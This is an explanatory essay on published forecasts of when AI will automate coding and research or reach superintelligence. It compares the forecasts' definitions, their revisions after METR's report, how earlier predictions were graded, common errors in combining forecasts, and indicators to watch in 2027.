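Published forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the typical professional.

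In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI, each with a list of tests. The weaker question includes learning an old video game, and the stronger one requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster could expect AI to automate most office work in 2028 and still give a later date for the stronger question because of the robot test.

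AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Futures Project notes that the answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability.

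| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | AI can do all AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
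| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in the sense above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 |

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That forecast does not depend on acceleration, because if horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach about nine months of work by then at 50% success. On the halved path, they would reach about six weeks.

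Company forecasts can be hard to grade. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", which Amodei described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, but did not say exactly what would count. Redwood Research tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true.

The institute's panel answered in spring, and the Metaculus medians date from July. Neither takes account of METR's November report, so they differ from the AI Futures forecasts partly because they rest on different evidence.

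### Revisions after METR's report

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. They had added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. The method subtracts one from the speed-up factor, because a factor of one means no help, and assumes that the result keeps doubling every 3.6 to five months. AI Futures Project puts the automated coder at a 20-fold speed-up. If AI currently makes engineers three times as fast, the result has to grow from 2 to 19, which takes 12 to 16 months. If AI only makes them twice as fast, this takes just four or five months longer, so the forecast depends much more on whether the doublings continue.

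Three months later, the same group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance before 2029.

They used METR's round figures to calculate that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a factor that high in November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then estimated the date in several ways.

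| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures model that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

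The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping evidence from one company. The February date also depends on taking METR's uncertain estimate as fact. When a result seemed only 4% likely beforehand, a measurement that shows it should be doubted more. Suppose the 4% was well judged, and METR's report was five times as likely to appear if the factor really was 1.7 or more than if it wasn't. The chance that the factor was 1.7 or more would then be about 17%.

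That calculation is probably too harsh, because the 4% came from a model that the group now thinks was wrong. But at the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's factor would be about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that these would overturn the main conclusion.

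Ryan Greenblatt also revised his view. Rodriguez reports that he said he had been seriously wrong and now takes the possibility of superintelligence within one to two years much more seriously. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such near dates as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom expect those risks in a few years.

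In the same month, Naam drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. He thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading benchmarks. His evidence should lower the estimated chance that AI will soon be able to do research unaided.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for superhuman AI to arrive, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many people remember the paper as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. The mode and median can be years apart. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to each later year has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030.

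In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. In July 2026, after a preliminary look at newer data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, takeoff takes place in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028.

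The 65% grade gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Results on individual predictions were mixed. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

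A writer at Second Thoughts misread the low grade for AI's help with research, 17%, as meaning that AI helped only 17% as much as predicted. Kokotajlo replied that this help had grown about as fast as expected, but that the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. By spring 2026, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and company valuations had caught up with it. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

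Other forecasts have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual result was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Applying the same correction to every forecast would have improved some and made others worse.

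On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 at the start of 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026, although AI became far more capable in between. Part of such a shift can happen just because time passes without the event. If someone spreads their probability evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, their median is mid-2028. If 2026 then passes without the event, their median moves to the start of 2029. Demanding tests and a changing group of forecasters may explain some of the rest. A later date is therefore poor evidence that AI has slowed down.

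In December 2025, the AI Futures group also pushed back its dates for full coding automation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Reversals like these are a good reason to publish a range. Lifland's 80% interval in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which includes most of the group's estimates since then.

### Errors in combining forecasts

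The AI Futures revision and Shlegeris's forecast both rely heavily on METR's report, so after November a reader could easily have counted that report several times. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and the report alone justifies moving to three to one for acceleration, a 75% chance. If the reader then counts the revision and the forecast as two further pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by three, the odds rise to 27 to one, or 96%. The analysis in those two may add something, but far less than a new measurement from another company would.

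People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, not 50%. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain their own acceleration. If someone thinks that condition has a 40% chance of holding, the model justifies giving the one-year date at most about a 40% chance.

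Slowdowns matter in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI that can do all AI research has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody intervenes, and a 10% chance if companies or governments slow development. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 45%, so the forecast drops from likely to slightly less likely than not. Forecasters' own warnings could make a slowdown more likely, since AI Futures published its dates partly to argue for a pause.

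Estimating how much a slowdown would help is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, which predicts what the world will look like if something happens, from a causal one, which estimates the effect of that event. Companies are more likely to pause when their models are advancing alarmingly fast. So AI might be more capable in 2028 in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one, even if every pause delays progress.

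AI systems can now do some of this forecasting. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It also reports that, about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts think they still trail the best people on these. So they are better suited to predicting next year's benchmark scores than to judging what a pause would achieve.

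### Indicators for 2027

An annual review is too slow at the current pace. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that rapid progress forced the International AI Safety Report, an annual review led by Bengio, to publish an early update in October 2025. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews. AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter.

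The thresholds below are illustrative, like the weights. Anyone using them should fix the values before the data arrive.

| Check in | Indicator and latest value | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Anthropic's postponed pretraining run | Starts on schedule | Anthropic postpones it again |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up (METR's was about 2) | 2 or more, mostly due to AI | Below 1.5 |
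| Early 2027 | 2027 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (about $725 billion for 2026) | Above $1.1 trillion | Below $900 billion |
| June 2027 | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads (26% in August 2026) | Above 50% | Below 35% |
| June 2027 | OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks (about 16 minutes in October 2026) | Above 1 hour | Below 25 minutes |
| September 2027 | METR's 50% horizon (about 40 hours in September 2026) | Above 640 hours | Below 160 hours |
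| September 2027 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (about $135 billion in September 2026) | Above $540 billion | Below $270 billion |
| December 2027 | Best public ECI score (167 in September 2026) | 192 or more | 181 or less |

The ECI thresholds lie halfway between the constant path and the paths on either side of it. The METR thresholds correspond to doubling times of three and six months. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled every four months, it would be roughly one hour in June, so a result above that would answer Naam's main objection. The threshold for Claude's share of research fits an extrapolation by Todd, quoted by Zvi, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

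Revenue must be interpreted more carefully, because Anthropic has grown partly by taking customers from OpenAI. Todd suggests watching whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue, since that would mean the whole industry is speeding up.

A result between the two thresholds should leave the weights roughly where they are. Several results on the same side justify a smaller revision than the same number of independent results would, because the ECI and METR's horizons test similar skills, and three of the eight indicators concern Anthropic alone. If a score falls short after a company has paused training, the forecaster should also record the pause. The shortfall counts towards the halved path while the pause lasts, but it is not evidence that AI has stopped speeding up research.
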